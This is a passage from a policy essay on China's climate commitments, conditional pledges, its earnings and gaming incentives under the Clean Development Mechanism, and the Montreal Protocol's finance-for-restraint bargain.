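The next review, in October 2026, was much larger, covering 127 pledges from 154 members of the Paris Agreement, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). If countries carry out only the unconditional parts of their pledges, global emissions in 2035 will be 6 per cent below their 2019 level. If they also met the conditional parts, emissions would be 9 per cent below it, The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reported. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60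 per cent.

In an earlier update, the conditional parts of the pledges made even less difference. They would have lowered the 2035 emissions of 113 countries from 32.1 to 31.4 billion tonnes, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). The group included rich countries, whose pledges are mostly unconditional, so this total is weak evidence of what support would achieve in a poor country.

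### Did the money come?

Developed countries missed the Copenhagen deadline. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose governments rely on its count, they provided or mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. They met the goal two years late, in 2022, when the total reached $115.9 billion.

Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, put the true value for 2022 at no more than $35 billion. Most of the difference comes from loans, which made up about two-thirds of the public money and which the OECD counts at their full amount. If a government borrows $100 million for a solar plant and saves $10 million in interest compared with a commercial loan, the OECD's total rises by $100 million, although the borrower is only $10 million better off. Oxfam also objected that donors had counted the full value of projects that had little to do with the climate. India's finance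 ministry had disputed an earlier OECD total on similar grounds in 2015.

Both counts are defensible because governments never agreed on what the $100 billion should include. A loan can make possible a project that nobody else would have financed, so it may be worth more to the borrower than the interest saved. But if the goal was to compensate for the extra cost of cleaner choices, Oxfam's method is closer to what Article 4.3 describes. A condition such as Article 4.7 is therefore very hard to apply, because the two sides can disagree about whether rich countries kept their promise in a given year.

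Some figures for climate finance are much larger because they include more kinds of spending. The UN put worldwide flows at an average of $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times, but that total includes private investment in rich countries and household spending on electric cars and heat pumps.

In Baku in 2024, governments replaced the $100 billion goal with a goal of $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, which developed countries would take the lead in raising. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, they called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035 and started a two-year work programme on climate finance, which covers developed countries' duty to pay under the Paris Agreement. They also adopted a programme to help developing countries put climate technology into use. None of these decisions releases a country from its pledge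 if support does not arrive.

COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, failed to agree on a "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In a draft text dated 19 November, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), negotiators recognised the urgency of "enhancing action and support". This wording pairs action with support, as the Bali plan did, without making either conditional on the other. According to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), access to finance is a particular obstacle for countries planning how to adapt to climate change, and although 146 countries have begun preparing national adaptation plans, only 81 developing countries have submitted one.

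### China's letter of January 2010

China had relied on Article 4.7 at home before it did so in its pledges. In its first national climate programme, issued in 2007 for the period to 2010, China quoted the clause near the beginning but also promised to "sincerely carry out all the tasks" in the programme. Before the Copenhagen conference, its planning agency, the NDRC, asked for institutional arrangements to make sure developed countries supplied the technology and money they had promised.

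On 28 January 2010 Su Wei, who headed the agency's climate department, reported China's targets for 2020 to the convention's secretariat in a letter that Raman quotes. China would try to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent from the 2005 level, raise the share of non-fossil energy to about 15 per cent and plant 40 million hectares of forest. Su wrote that these actions were voluntary and that China would implement them in accordance with the convention, "in particular Article 4, paragraph 7".

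The letter invoked the clause and, read literally, made China's targets depend on foreign support. India's letter, sent two days later, used almost the same wording. Neither letter mentioned the Copenhagen Accord, although governments were sending their targets in response to it. Both countries instead cited the convention's articles on reporting, which let them take part without endorsing the Accord as a replacement for the convention.

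Premier Wen Jiabao made China's position clearer the next day, in letters to the UN secretary-general and the Danish prime minister. He asked developed countries for a detailed plan for the promised $30 billion, and wanted developing countries' future actions to depend on foreign finance and technology. But he wrote that China would "take active steps" to meet its own targets (Chee, 2010, *Chinese PM reaffirms primacy of UN for climate negotiations*). During the Copenhagen conference, vice foreign minister He Yafei had told the Financial Times that developed countries were legally obliged to pay but that China would probably not take a share of the money.

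China cited the condition but did not use it, probably because it valued control over its targets more than the money. At Cancun in December 2010, after a report that Beijing might let the UN make its target binding, the Chinese delegate Liu Zhenmin called the pledge "autonomous" and "not negotiable" (Li and Li 2010, *No changes for China's position on emissions*). Asking for support would also have opened the supported actions to international verification, which China had resisted at Copenhagen. Citing Article 4.7 helped China present the target as a voluntary act by a developing country rather than an obligation to other governments.

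The same combination appeared in workshops for negotiators. China (2010) told one in Bangkok that developing countries' actions were "contingent" on support, and cited Article 4.7 for its own actions. The slides are dated April 2010 but include measures that began later that year. China (2012) repeated both points in Bonn. Yet its slides also showed that the legislature had already included a 17 per cent cut in carbon intensity in the five-year plan for 2011 to 2015, and that the government had issued a plan to carry it out. Pilot schemes for trading emission permits were under way in two provinces and five cities.

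### The pledges of 2015, 2021 and 2025

None of China's three pledges under the Paris Agreement makes its targets conditional on foreign finance or technology. In 2015 China promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that its carbon intensity would fall by 60 to 65 per cent from its 2005 level. It gave as reasons its own needs, including energy and food security, and its sense of responsibility. In a separate section of the document, on the negotiations, China asked developed countries to fund developing countries' efforts.

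In 2021 China moved the peak to "before 2030" and raised the intensity target to more than 65 per cent. It also reported that carbon intensity in 2020 had been 48.4 per cent below the 2005 level, which exceeded the target in the letter that cited Article 4.7. It did not wait for the $100 billion, which developed countries had yet to deliver. Chinese companies had by then earned a good deal from selling emission credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, but the target was not conditional on this income.

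The 2025 pledge is the first to include an absolute cut, committing China to reduce its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. When President Xi Jinping announced the target, he said that meeting it would require "a supportive and open international environment" as well as China's own efforts. This is the closest China has recently come to setting a condition, but he did not say how to judge whether it had been met, and he did not ask for aid. He may have had trade in mind, since many governments have put tariffs on Chinese solar panels and electric cars.

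China now also supplies support. At the Baku conference, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said China had provided or mobilised more than 177 billion yuan (about $24 billion) for other developing countries since 2016. China regards this money as voluntary, and so does not accept the duty to pay that developed countries have. It still argues that developed countries owe support to developing ones, but it would struggle to present itself as unable to act without help.

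### How often China cited the clause and how often it waited

China cited Article 4.7 at least five times between 1996 and 2012, first with the Group of 77 in the talks before Kyoto, then on its own in the 2007 programme, the 2010 letter and the two workshops. The real number must be much higher, since negotiators repeat their positions at every session. Wen's letters and the planning agency's paper made a similar case without citing the clause. China is not known to have held back any of its national climate targets until money or technology arrived.

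This record has two weaknesses as evidence of what China would do elsewhere. First, the targets suited China, which wanted to save energy, reduce its dependence on imported fuel and build new industries. Second, the 2010 intensity target allowed total emissions to keep rising, and many analysts thought at the time that it was close to what existing policies would achieve. It would have been much harder for China to accept a limit it did not want than to carry out such a target without help.

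The record also doesn't show what China might have offered in return for more support. A government that expects no help can choose a lower target and call it unconditional. Unlike Colombia, China never published the difference between what it would do alone and what it would do with help.

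## What did China gain from the Clean Development Mechanism?

China never waited for the support that Article 4.7 refers to, but Chinese companies earned billions of dollars from abroad by cutting emissions. The money came through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a part of the Kyoto Protocol that let industrialised countries and their companies pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them towards their own targets. The buyers paid because it was usually cheaper to cut a tonne of emissions in China than in Germany, not because the articles on finance required them to.

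### How a project earned credits

A CDM credit, called a certified emission reduction (CER), represents one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell credits from a wind farm that will generate 100 GWh a year.

1. The company estimates the baseline, meaning the emissions that would occur without the wind farm. If other power stations would have emitted 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the baseline is 90,000 tonnes a year. The company must also show additionality, which means that the cut would not have happened without the credits. It usually does this by calculating that the wind farm would otherwise earn too low a return.
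2. The Chinese government approves the project.
3. The company hires an accredited auditor to validate the plans and send them to the CDM Executive Board, a UN body. The Board registers the project after eight weeks unless somebody requests a review.
4. Once the wind farm is running, the company monitors its output. A different auditor checks the figures and certifies the cut.
5. The Board issues 90,000 credits for the year and sets aside 2 per cent of them for a fund that helps vulnerable countries adapt to climate change.
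6. The company sells the remaining 88,200 credits to, say, a German power company, which may then emit 88,200 tonnes more than its other permits allow.

China accepted no limit on its emissions at any of these steps. Another company could build a coal plant next to the wind farm, and the credits would still be valid. This made an accurate baseline very important. If China had also had a cap, it would have had to make up for an overestimated baseline by cutting more elsewhere. Without one, a credit for a cut that never happened let the German company emit more with no matching cut in China.

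The CDM also set the amount of support differently from Article 4.3 of the climate convention, under which rich countries pay the extra cost of the cleaner option. In the earlier example, 100 GWh of wind power cost $2 million more than coal. The wind farm would earn about $0.9 million from credits at $10 each, less than half the extra cost, and over $2.6 million at $30 each. The price depended mostly on demand in Europe, so a project that could cut emissions cheaply could make a large profit.

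The Executive Board was supposed to reject projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2024), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, studied the projects that Chinese manufacturing firms had proposed. The Board received 64 per cent of the proposals and registered 95 per cent of those. Most of the screening therefore happened earlier, when auditors hired by the companies examined the plans. The screening had some effect, since projects with a higher stated return were less likely to be registered, but the companies calculated these returns themselves, often with the help of consultants.

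### China's share and income

China was the largest host by any measure, although its share depends on what one counts.

| Measure | China's share |
|---|---|
| Contracts signed in 2007 | 73% |
| Registered projects, 2011 | 45% |
| Credits issued by 2024 | 51% |
| Yearly credits expected from all registered projects, end of 2022 | 59% |

The World Bank calculated the first figure, which China Daily (2008) reported. The third comes from Chen and colleagues, who count 1.2 billion Chinese credits. India, the next largest issuer, had 13 per cent. The last figure, from UNFCCC's *Distribution of expected CERs from registered projects by Host Party* (2022), is probably higher than China's share of issued credits because many projects never claimed the credits they had forecast. Of the 8,246 projects and programmes in UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism*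 (2025), only 3,740 had received a credit.

China had many large factories and power stations, which suited the mechanism. China Daily reported that administering a project of almost any size could cost up to $200,000, so investors preferred projects that yielded millions of credits. A village biogas project in Malawi might spend most of its income on paperwork. CDC Climat Research's *10 lessons from 10 years of CDM* (2012) found that five countries had produced 93 per cent of the credits.

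China's income is harder to establish because buyers and sellers kept many contract prices private. Soon after the Copenhagen conference, analysts expected China to make $8 billion by 2012, according to Energy Risk's *Chinese CER market in pricing limbo post Cop15*. The Board had issued about 1.4 billion credits worldwide by August 2013. If half were Chinese, $8 billion would mean an average price of about $11 per credit.

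Some large contracts paid less. A World Bank facility agreed to buy almost 130 million credits from two Chinese chemical plants for €775 million, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group (EIA 2010). That is about €6, or roughly $8, a credit. If all Chinese credits had sold at that price, China would have earned between $5 billion and $6 billion. Even the higher estimate comes to little more than $1 billion a year, or about 0.02 per cent of China's GDP in 2010, so the money mattered far more to particular factories than to the country.

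### How Beijing steered the scheme

The Chinese government regulated these sales through the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that later sent China's 2020 targets to the UN. The NDRC approved each project under rules that four ministries issued in October 2005. *Implementation of New Clean Development Mechanism Measures* (Huang, 2006) describes a procedure in which experts had 30 days to review a proposal, a board of officials examined it, and the NDRC normally decided within another 20 days.

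Only companies that were wholly or majority Chinese-owned could apply. A foreign chemical company that owned 60 per cent of a factory in Shanghai could not sell credits from it, but one that owned 40 per cent could share in the income. The rule kept most of the profit in Chinese hands.

The 2005 rules also treated emission reductions as a resource that belonged to the state, which shared the income with each project's owner. The state's portion varied by type of project:

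- 65 per cent for projects that cut HFCs and PFCs, two groups of industrial gases with very strong warming effects.
- 30 per cent for nitrous oxide (N2O), which some chemical plants emit.
- 2 per cent for energy efficiency, renewable energy, methane capture and forestry.

Projects approved before 12 October 2005 were exempt. The levy was heaviest where emissions cuts were cheapest, so it partly taxed windfall profits and partly steered investment towards energy, which the government considered more useful. The state's share went into the Ministry of Finance's China Clean Development Mechanism Fund, which paid for climate policy work and lent to low-carbon projects. Foreign buyers were in effect helping to finance Chinese climate policy but had no say in how the fund used the money.

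The NDRC never published a minimum price, but traders understood that it would not approve contracts much below €8 a credit. This prevented Chinese companies from undercutting one another, which was a danger when so many were selling to a few European buyers. The World Bank facility paid only about €6, so the floor can't have applied to every contract. The NDRC may have accepted less for industrial gases, which cost almost nothing to destroy.

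Ecosystem Marketplace's *China Successfully Uses Market* (2012) reports that the World Bank, the Swiss government and Germany's technical cooperation agency helped China set up its side of the scheme by paying for an early study of the country's prospects. The NDRC had approved 22 projects by March 2006 and more than 2,300 by December 2009, although the UN had registered only 730 of those, according to China Briefing's *China Revises Measures on Clean Development Mechanism Projects* (2011).

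When the ministries revised the rules in August 2011, they kept the state's share at 65 per cent for HFC projects, 30 per cent for nitrous oxide projects at adipic acid plants, and 2 per cent for most other projects. They cut it to 5 per cent for PFC projects and 10 per cent for nitrous oxide projects at nitric acid plants. They also set up a council, led by the NDRC and the science ministry, to review projects. Under the revised rules, projects should promote the transfer of environmentally friendly technology.

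### The refrigerant factories

Projects at factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, paid most of the 65 per cent levy. These factories also produce a small amount of a waste gas, HFC-23, which they could burn in an incinerator to claim credits. The CDM counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a factor the UN's climate science panel later raised to 14,800. The table shows what one tonne would bring in at an illustrative price of €10 a credit, ignoring the 2 per cent that the UN sets aside.

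| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Credits for one tonne of HFC-23 | 11,700 |
| Sale at €10 a credit | €117,000 |
| State levy of 65 per cent | €76,050 |
| Left for the factory | €40,950 |
| Cost of destroying the gas | under €1,170 |

Öko-Institut (2014), a German research institute, estimates that cutting HFC-23 emissions costs less than €0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent at existing projects. Other estimates are somewhat higher. According to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, buyers paid about $140,000 per tonne of HFC-23, or 70 times the cost, which implies a cost of about $2,000 per tonne. Under the formula in Article 4.3, donors would have owed only the cost of the cuts, but CDM buyers paid the market price for every credit.

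An incinerator planned for a factory in the city of Quzhou would cost $5 million and earn about $500 million in credits, according to a 2006 New York Times report quoted in SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*. The levy would take nearly two-thirds of that income and still leave the factory about 35 times what it had spent. The factory's owners would share the profit with a Chinese government energy fund and the consultants and bankers who had arranged the deal from London.

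This made the waste gas worth producing. For example, a factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year might be able to keep its HFC-23 waste down to 2 per cent, or 200 tonnes, with careful operation. If it let the waste rise to 3 per cent, it would have another 100 tonnes to burn, which would earn it almost €4 million more after the levy and the cost of destruction.

The Board saw this risk early and set limits. Only plants that had already been operating could earn credits, which removed the most obvious abuse, building a refrigerant factory for the sake of its waste. The Board also capped the refrigerant output that counted towards credits at past levels, and the waste that counted at the plant's past rate or 3 per cent, whichever was lower.

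The limits did not remove the incentive for plants already in the scheme. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found from the monitoring data of registered projects that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. EIA describes two plants whose waste rates rose once they became eligible for credits. At several others, refrigerant output matched the creditable amount each year, after having been lower or more variable.

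Managers seem to have produced extra waste on purpose, since demand is unlikely to have matched the UN's ceiling at several plants year after year. These comparisons don't prove it, because a factory's waste rate also depends on demand and on the age of its equipment.

Still, most of the destruction seems to have been real. Hui (2015) reports that China's HFC-23 projects had burned about 30,600 tonnes and earned 299 million credits by May 2012. At 11,700 credits a tonne, that would have earned about 358 million, so roughly a sixth of the destroyed gas had earned no credits by then. Part of the gap may only reflect delays in issuing credits, but limits on eligible output also account for some of it. The uncredited cuts may nearly equal the excess credits, in which case the HFC-23 projects did little net harm to the climate, though the buyers paid far too much either way.

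### The ban on HFC-23 credits and China's response

In late 2010 the Board agreed to revise the rules for HFC-23, and the European Union was considering a ban on the credits. China responded by threatening to release the gas unless the payments continued, according to *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* (2010) by Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that wanted the ban. The group compared the demand to a ransom and put China's income from these projects at nearly $1 billion by then.

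Whatever its exact wording, the threat was credible because China had not promised to destroy HFC-23. It had only allowed its factories to sell credits for doing so, and they could stop when the buyers left. If a law had required destruction, the factories would have struggled to show that the credits had caused the cuts. The CDM therefore discouraged the Chinese government from choosing the cheapest solution, which was to order factories to burn the gas at their own expense.

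The EU banned the use of HFC-23 credits after April 2013, but China could probably have afforded to keep destroying the gas without them. According to EIA's *Subsidies for super greenhouse gas manufacture must be eliminated*, the Chinese government claimed to hold $700 million from HFC-23 credits, which EIA calculated would pay to destroy all of China's HFC-23 until 2050. This sum is consistent with the other figures, since 65 per cent of $1 billion is $650 million.

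### Did the projects bring technology?

Article 4.7 promised developing countries technology as well as finance. The CDM's rules did not require technology transfer, but foreign buyers could bring equipment or know-how along with their money, and some clearly did.

*The Clean Development Mechanism and the International Diffusion of Technologies* (2008), by Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière, is the best-known early study. It used the design documents of the 644 projects that the Board had registered by May 2007 and recorded whether each one described importing equipment, know-how or both. It found a transfer in 43 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 84 per cent of the expected emission cuts. Large projects were more likely to involve a transfer, and the probability was 50 per cent higher for projects in subsidiaries of companies from industrialised countries.

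In a second study, published in 2009, the three economists compared the main host countries:

| Host | Projects with a technology transfer |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 68% |
| China | 59% |
| Brazil | 40% |
| India | 12% |

China did well even though its ownership rule excluded foreign-controlled subsidiaries, which were the most likely to bring technology. The study attributes China's success to its strong technical capabilities and the investment opportunities in its fast-growing economy. India's low rate of technology transfer is not necessarily a failure, because Indian projects may have relied more on technology already available in India.

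Both studies rely on documents that companies wrote to win approval. Buying a Danish turbine and learning to operate it counts as a transfer, even if nobody in China learned how to build one. The documents also can't show whether the company would have bought the same turbine without the CDM. Between 2005 and 2009, China required 70 per cent of each wind turbine, by value, to be made in Chinese factories. That rule probably did more than the CDM to create China's turbine industry. Foreign manufacturers had to produce locally to sell there, and Chinese companies bought design licences from smaller European manufacturers.

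Scores for sustainable development are also incomplete. In a study of the 202 Chinese projects registered by May 2008, IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, published an assessment method that includes technology among its indicators. Most of the indicators concern energy, so the method does not suit HFC-23 and nitrous oxide projects. A waste-gas incinerator probably gives a factory little knowledge that it can use elsewhere.

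### The dispute over wind tariffs

Wind farms were a much more common use of the CDM than incinerators, and the state took only 2 per cent of their income from credits. By the late 2000s nearly every new Chinese wind farm was applying for credits, and each had to argue that it would not be built without them. Together, these claims implied that China would have built almost no wind power without the CDM, even though its government had set national targets for wind.

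The return on a Chinese wind farm depended on the tariff, which was the price the grid company paid for its electricity. The government set or approved this tariff. Developers usually compared their return with a benchmark of 8 per cent. Suppose a wind farm costs 410 million yuan to build, generates 100 GWh a year for 20 years and costs 9 million yuan a year to run. At a tariff of 0.54 yuan per kilowatt-hour, it returns about 9 per cent, so investors would build it anyway. At 0.48 yuan, it returns only about 7 per cent, so it qualifies as needing carbon credits.

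In the second case the developer can sell 88,200 credits a year, worth about 6 million yuan at €8 each, which brings the return back to about 9 per cent. The lower tariff also saves the grid company 6 million yuan a year. Foreign buyers of credits now pay what Chinese electricity users would have paid.

In 2009 members of the Executive Board began to suspect that the Chinese government was lowering tariffs for this reason, and that December the Board rejected ten Chinese wind farms. Chinese officials denied the charge. Tariffs could also have fallen because turbines were becoming cheaper and because some provinces had set high prices at first to attract developers.

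*Making Carbon Offsets Work in the Developing World* (He and Morse, 2010) attributes the dispute to a problem with the additionality test itself. Where the state sets the price of electricity, a wind farm's profitability is a policy choice, so nobody can say what return it would have earned without the government's influence. The Board could reject projects with suspicious tariffs, but it had no neutral price to compare those tariffs with.

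The Board had made this harder for itself with an earlier rule that let developers ignore clean-energy subsidies introduced after November 2001 when they calculated a baseline. The rule had a sensible purpose, because a government that subsidised wind power would otherwise disqualify its own wind farms from the CDM. But it also meant that a developer could claim credits for a project that a domestic subsidy had already made profitable.

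China's policies also let some credits count twice. An emissions cut at a Chinese wind farm helped China meet its promise to reduce its carbon intensity by 2020, even though a European company had bought the credit to meet its own target. No rule at the time required China to adjust its figures.

### What happened to emissions at Chinese firms

Chen and colleagues evaluated the scheme using emissions data instead of project documents. They linked manufacturing projects to a Chinese environmental database covering 2001 to 2010, and matched each firm that registered a project with similar firms that had not applied. Most of these projects recovered waste heat, switched to cleaner fuels or saved energy in other ways.

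On average, a project was supposed to cut emissions by about 150,000 tonnes a year. The firms had forecast a fall of about 20 per cent, according to the researchers' summary for VoxDev. In the four years after a project started, however, emissions at the registered firms rose by 49 per cent relative to the matched firms. Emissions at firms that proposed a project but did not get it registered rose by 25 per cent. The difference between the two groups is suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standards.

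The increase came from growth. Registered firms sold more and used more of every input, while their emissions per yuan of output hardly changed. Chen and colleagues built a model to separate two explanations. One is that firms that expect to grow are more likely to invest in a project, and would have emitted more anyway. The other is that a project helps a firm use energy more efficiently, which lowers its production costs and leads it to expand. In the 2025 version, they attribute 35 percentage points of the increase to the first explanation and 14 to the second.

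The 2024 draft estimates that 64 per cent of registered firms would not have invested without the CDM, so most of the credits went to projects that were additional in the ordinary sense. But these were the projects that raised emissions, because the new equipment allowed firms to grow. Stricter screening would not have helped much. In the model, it discouraged additional and non-additional firms about equally, and the share of credits going to non-additional firms stayed at around 30 per cent.

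This was a fairly good result for China, since its manufacturers got more efficient equipment, partly at foreign expense, and expanded. But the 2025 version estimates that the climate damage from higher emissions was four times the private gains from trading the credits. The study doesn't cover wind farms or other power projects, and its emissions data end in 2010, so it describes one part of the CDM in its early years. Its split between selection and growth also depends more on the model's assumptions about how firms decide than the 49 per cent figure does.

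A broader review, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2024), found similarly poor results. It pooled earlier evaluations of projects that had received almost 1 billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued, and estimated that less than 16 per cent of the credits represented real emission cuts. The share was 68 per cent for HFC-23 projects, while wind power projects showed no statistically significant cut.

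The review includes credits from other schemes and countries, so it does not directly measure China's record. Wind farms produced clean electricity, but the review found no significant emissions cut from them because developers would probably have built about as many without the credits. The refrigerant factories had the best results, although critics attacked them most. Nobody burns a waste gas unless someone pays for it or requires it, whereas many companies build wind farms to sell electricity.

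### The collapse of the market

Most of the credits went to companies in the EU's emissions trading system, which could use a limited number of them in place of European permits. In 2009 the EU decided that, from 2013, it would accept credits from newly registered projects only in the least developed countries, which excluded new projects in China. Credits from Chinese projects registered before 2013 could still qualify, except for the banned industrial gas credits, so developers hurried to register.

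The UNFCCC's annual reports show the rush and what followed:

| Period | Projects and programmes registered |
|---|---|
| Start to August 2012 | 4,576 |
| September 2012 to August 2013 | 2,856 |
| September 2013 to August 2014 | 388 |
| September 2014 to August 2015 | 134 |

The price of a credit had already collapsed, from more than €10 in early 2011 to less than €1 by the end of 2012. The recession had left European companies with more permits than they needed, and they were close to using up their quotas of foreign credits just as a large number of new ones came onto the market. The NDRC's price floor was useless once buyers could get credits elsewhere for a tenth of the price. Chinese companies with firm contracts could try to enforce them, but others had a registered project and almost no income from credits.

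The Board issued only 7.28 million credits in 2025 and registered no projects, according to the UNFCCC's *Status of CDM-MAP 2024–2025 implementation* (2025). Credits have sold for an average of $1.62 each on the UN's website, where individuals and companies can buy them to offset their emissions voluntarily.

The NDRC began to re-register some of the stranded projects in a domestic credit scheme for China's new carbon market, as Eco-Business' *China wants to feed UN projects into its new CO2 market* reported. At first it gave domestic credits only for cuts made before a project had joined the UN scheme, while it waited for the UN to clarify whether projects could switch. By then China had auditors, consultants and officials who knew how to measure and certify emission cuts. This experience may have been worth more in the long run than the UN credits, since Beijing was about to set up its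 own carbon trading.

A new mechanism under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement replaces the CDM. CDM projects can move to it if the host government approves. Governments extended the approval deadline from December 2025 to June 2026 (Fastmarkets, *Article 6.4*), but 1,097 of the 1,512 projects that applied still did not obtain approval (Fastmarkets, *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline*).

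Host countries now have reason to be more careful because every member of the Paris Agreement has its own target. A host that authorises a credit for another country's target must add the tonne back to its own emissions account, so a government that sells its cheapest cuts may have to replace them with more expensive ones. China did not face this cost when it was the CDM's largest host.

### Payment without a cap

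The CDM brought China between $5 billion and $8 billion, a state fund for its climate policy, some foreign equipment and a trained carbon industry. China largely set the terms, because it decided which companies could take part, influenced the price and taxed the proceeds. In return it supplied emission cuts, some of them doubtful, from individual projects, but it remained free to increase its total emissions.

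The CDM also gave China a reason to avoid a cap. Only countries without one could host projects, and companies could earn credits by cutting emissions from sources that no law restricted. If China had accepted a cap, it could have sold spare permits under a separate part of the Kyoto Protocol, but only after meeting its own limit, whereas under the CDM it could sell cuts from the first tonne.

Nobody offered China money in exchange for a cap on its emissions, so we can't conclude that it would have refused. European companies wanted cheap credits and had no interest in China's total emissions. Their governments did want China to do more, but they had agreed in Berlin in 1995 not to ask developing countries for new commitments in the Kyoto talks. Any offer would also have had to be larger, because $1 billion a year was ample for a few dozen chemical plants but could never have persuaded China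 to cap the emissions of an economy worth several trillion dollars.

Once China could sell credits without accepting a limit on its emissions, buyers could offer it nothing in return for a limit except a higher price for the credits. A government that wants China to accept a compute cap in return for chips would face the same difficulty if it had already allowed chip sales to China.

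## Where else has restraint been exchanged for technology, and did the exchange hold?

CDM buyers never asked China to limit its emissions, so the scheme doesn't test whether a country keeps to a limit it accepted in return for foreign help. Three other agreements are closer tests. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries stopped making chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and richer countries paid for the change. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most of the world gave up nuclear weapons and received a claim to peaceful nuclear technology. In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its nuclear reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

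### The ozone treaty's condition

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. China and India stayed out at first, partly because substitutes cost more. In London in June 1990, members amended the treaty to provide money and technology, and China joined the following year.

The amendment added a provision similar to Article 4.7 of the climate convention. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, publishes the text as *Article 5*. Under paragraph 5, developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations, and their implementation of them, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the articles on finance and technology. In a June 1990 draft from the Secretariat, negotiators were still choosing between "depend upon" and "be subject to".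 They settled on "depend upon", which is weaker because "be subject to" is the usual way to write a legal condition.

But they also wrote a procedure, which the climate convention lacks. Suppose a country has to halve its use of CFCs and the money for converting its refrigerator factories has not come. If it has taken "all practicable steps", it can notify the secretariat in writing that it cannot comply because support has been inadequate. The members then consider the matter at their next meeting, and until they decide, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country. The decision needs a consensus or a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others, so neither group can outvote the other.

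The limit itself stays in force throughout. The country gets a pause in enforcement, and the other members judge whether its excuse is good.

The limits are also specific. The first limits gave developing countries ten more years than industrialised countries. For HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced CFCs, developing countries had to freeze production and consumption in 2013 at the average level of 2009 and 2010. They then had to cut both by 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025, and must end them by 2030, apart from a small allowance mainly for servicing old equipment. Anyone with the figures can check whether a country is on schedule, but the duty to run a national climate programme can't be checked this way.

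### How the Multilateral Fund pays

Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, a Multilateral Fund pays "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. The climate convention uses almost the same wording, but the ozone treaty makes it more specific. Members agree on a list of eligible types of cost, set a budget for each period, and divide it among the industrialised countries using the UN's scale for its own dues, so a donor's arrears are visible. An executive committee with equal numbers from developed and developing countries approves the spending.

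The wording on technology is stronger too. Members must take every practicable step to "ensure" that the best available substitutes reach developing countries under "fair and most favourable conditions", according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10A*. Climate negotiators considered both phrases in 1991 and dropped them.

Between 1991 and 2025, donors pledged $5.14 billion and the committee approved $4.49 billion of spending, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. That total, for all developing countries over 34 years, is less than the lowest estimate of what China alone earned from the CDM. The budgets run for three years at a time, so donors can regularly reconsider. In July 2026, delegates were discussing an initial estimate of the funding needed for 2027 to 2029 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

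### What China received and what it closed

China's use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by more than 12 per cent a year between 1986 and 1997, and by then China was the world's largest producer and consumer of them. Its first projects under the fund paid individual companies to convert. According to the World Bank (2014), this was slow and costly, and did nothing to stop other companies from expanding.

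From 1997 the World Bank and the Chinese government instead drew up a plan for each industry and held annual auctions, in which companies offered to give up a quantity of the chemicals at a stated price. The lowest bids per kilogram won contracts. The fund paid for results, and inspectors certified that the companies had dismantled their old equipment. The fund spent $440 million on the project, which ran until 2013. China shut its last six CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline.

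The auctions avoided the waste seen in the CDM's refrigerant projects, because a company asking for 70 times its costs would presumably have lost to a lower bidder.

The fund's committee later agreed to pay for cuts in HCFCs, giving China $265 million in 2011 for cuts by 2015 (IISD, 2011). In 2013 it promised up to $380 million more to end HCFC production by 2030, beginning with $95 million for the first four years. According to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013), the fund must verify progress before it releases further money, and it deducts any interest that China earns on the grants from later payments. Plants that take the money are not allowed to switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use that the treaty does not restrict.

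By the government's own count, China had eliminated about 628,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances by September 2025, more than half the total for all developing countries, its vice-minister of ecology said in Xinhua's *China makes significant contribution to ozone layer recovery* (2025). China had trade reasons to act as well as financial ones. The treaty restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, and Chinese exporters needed foreign buyers, who increasingly wanted CFC-free refrigerators.

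### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

In May 2018 a group led by American government scientists reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling about 50 per cent more slowly than between 2002 and 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2013, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) recounts that scientists later traced more than half of the increase to China.

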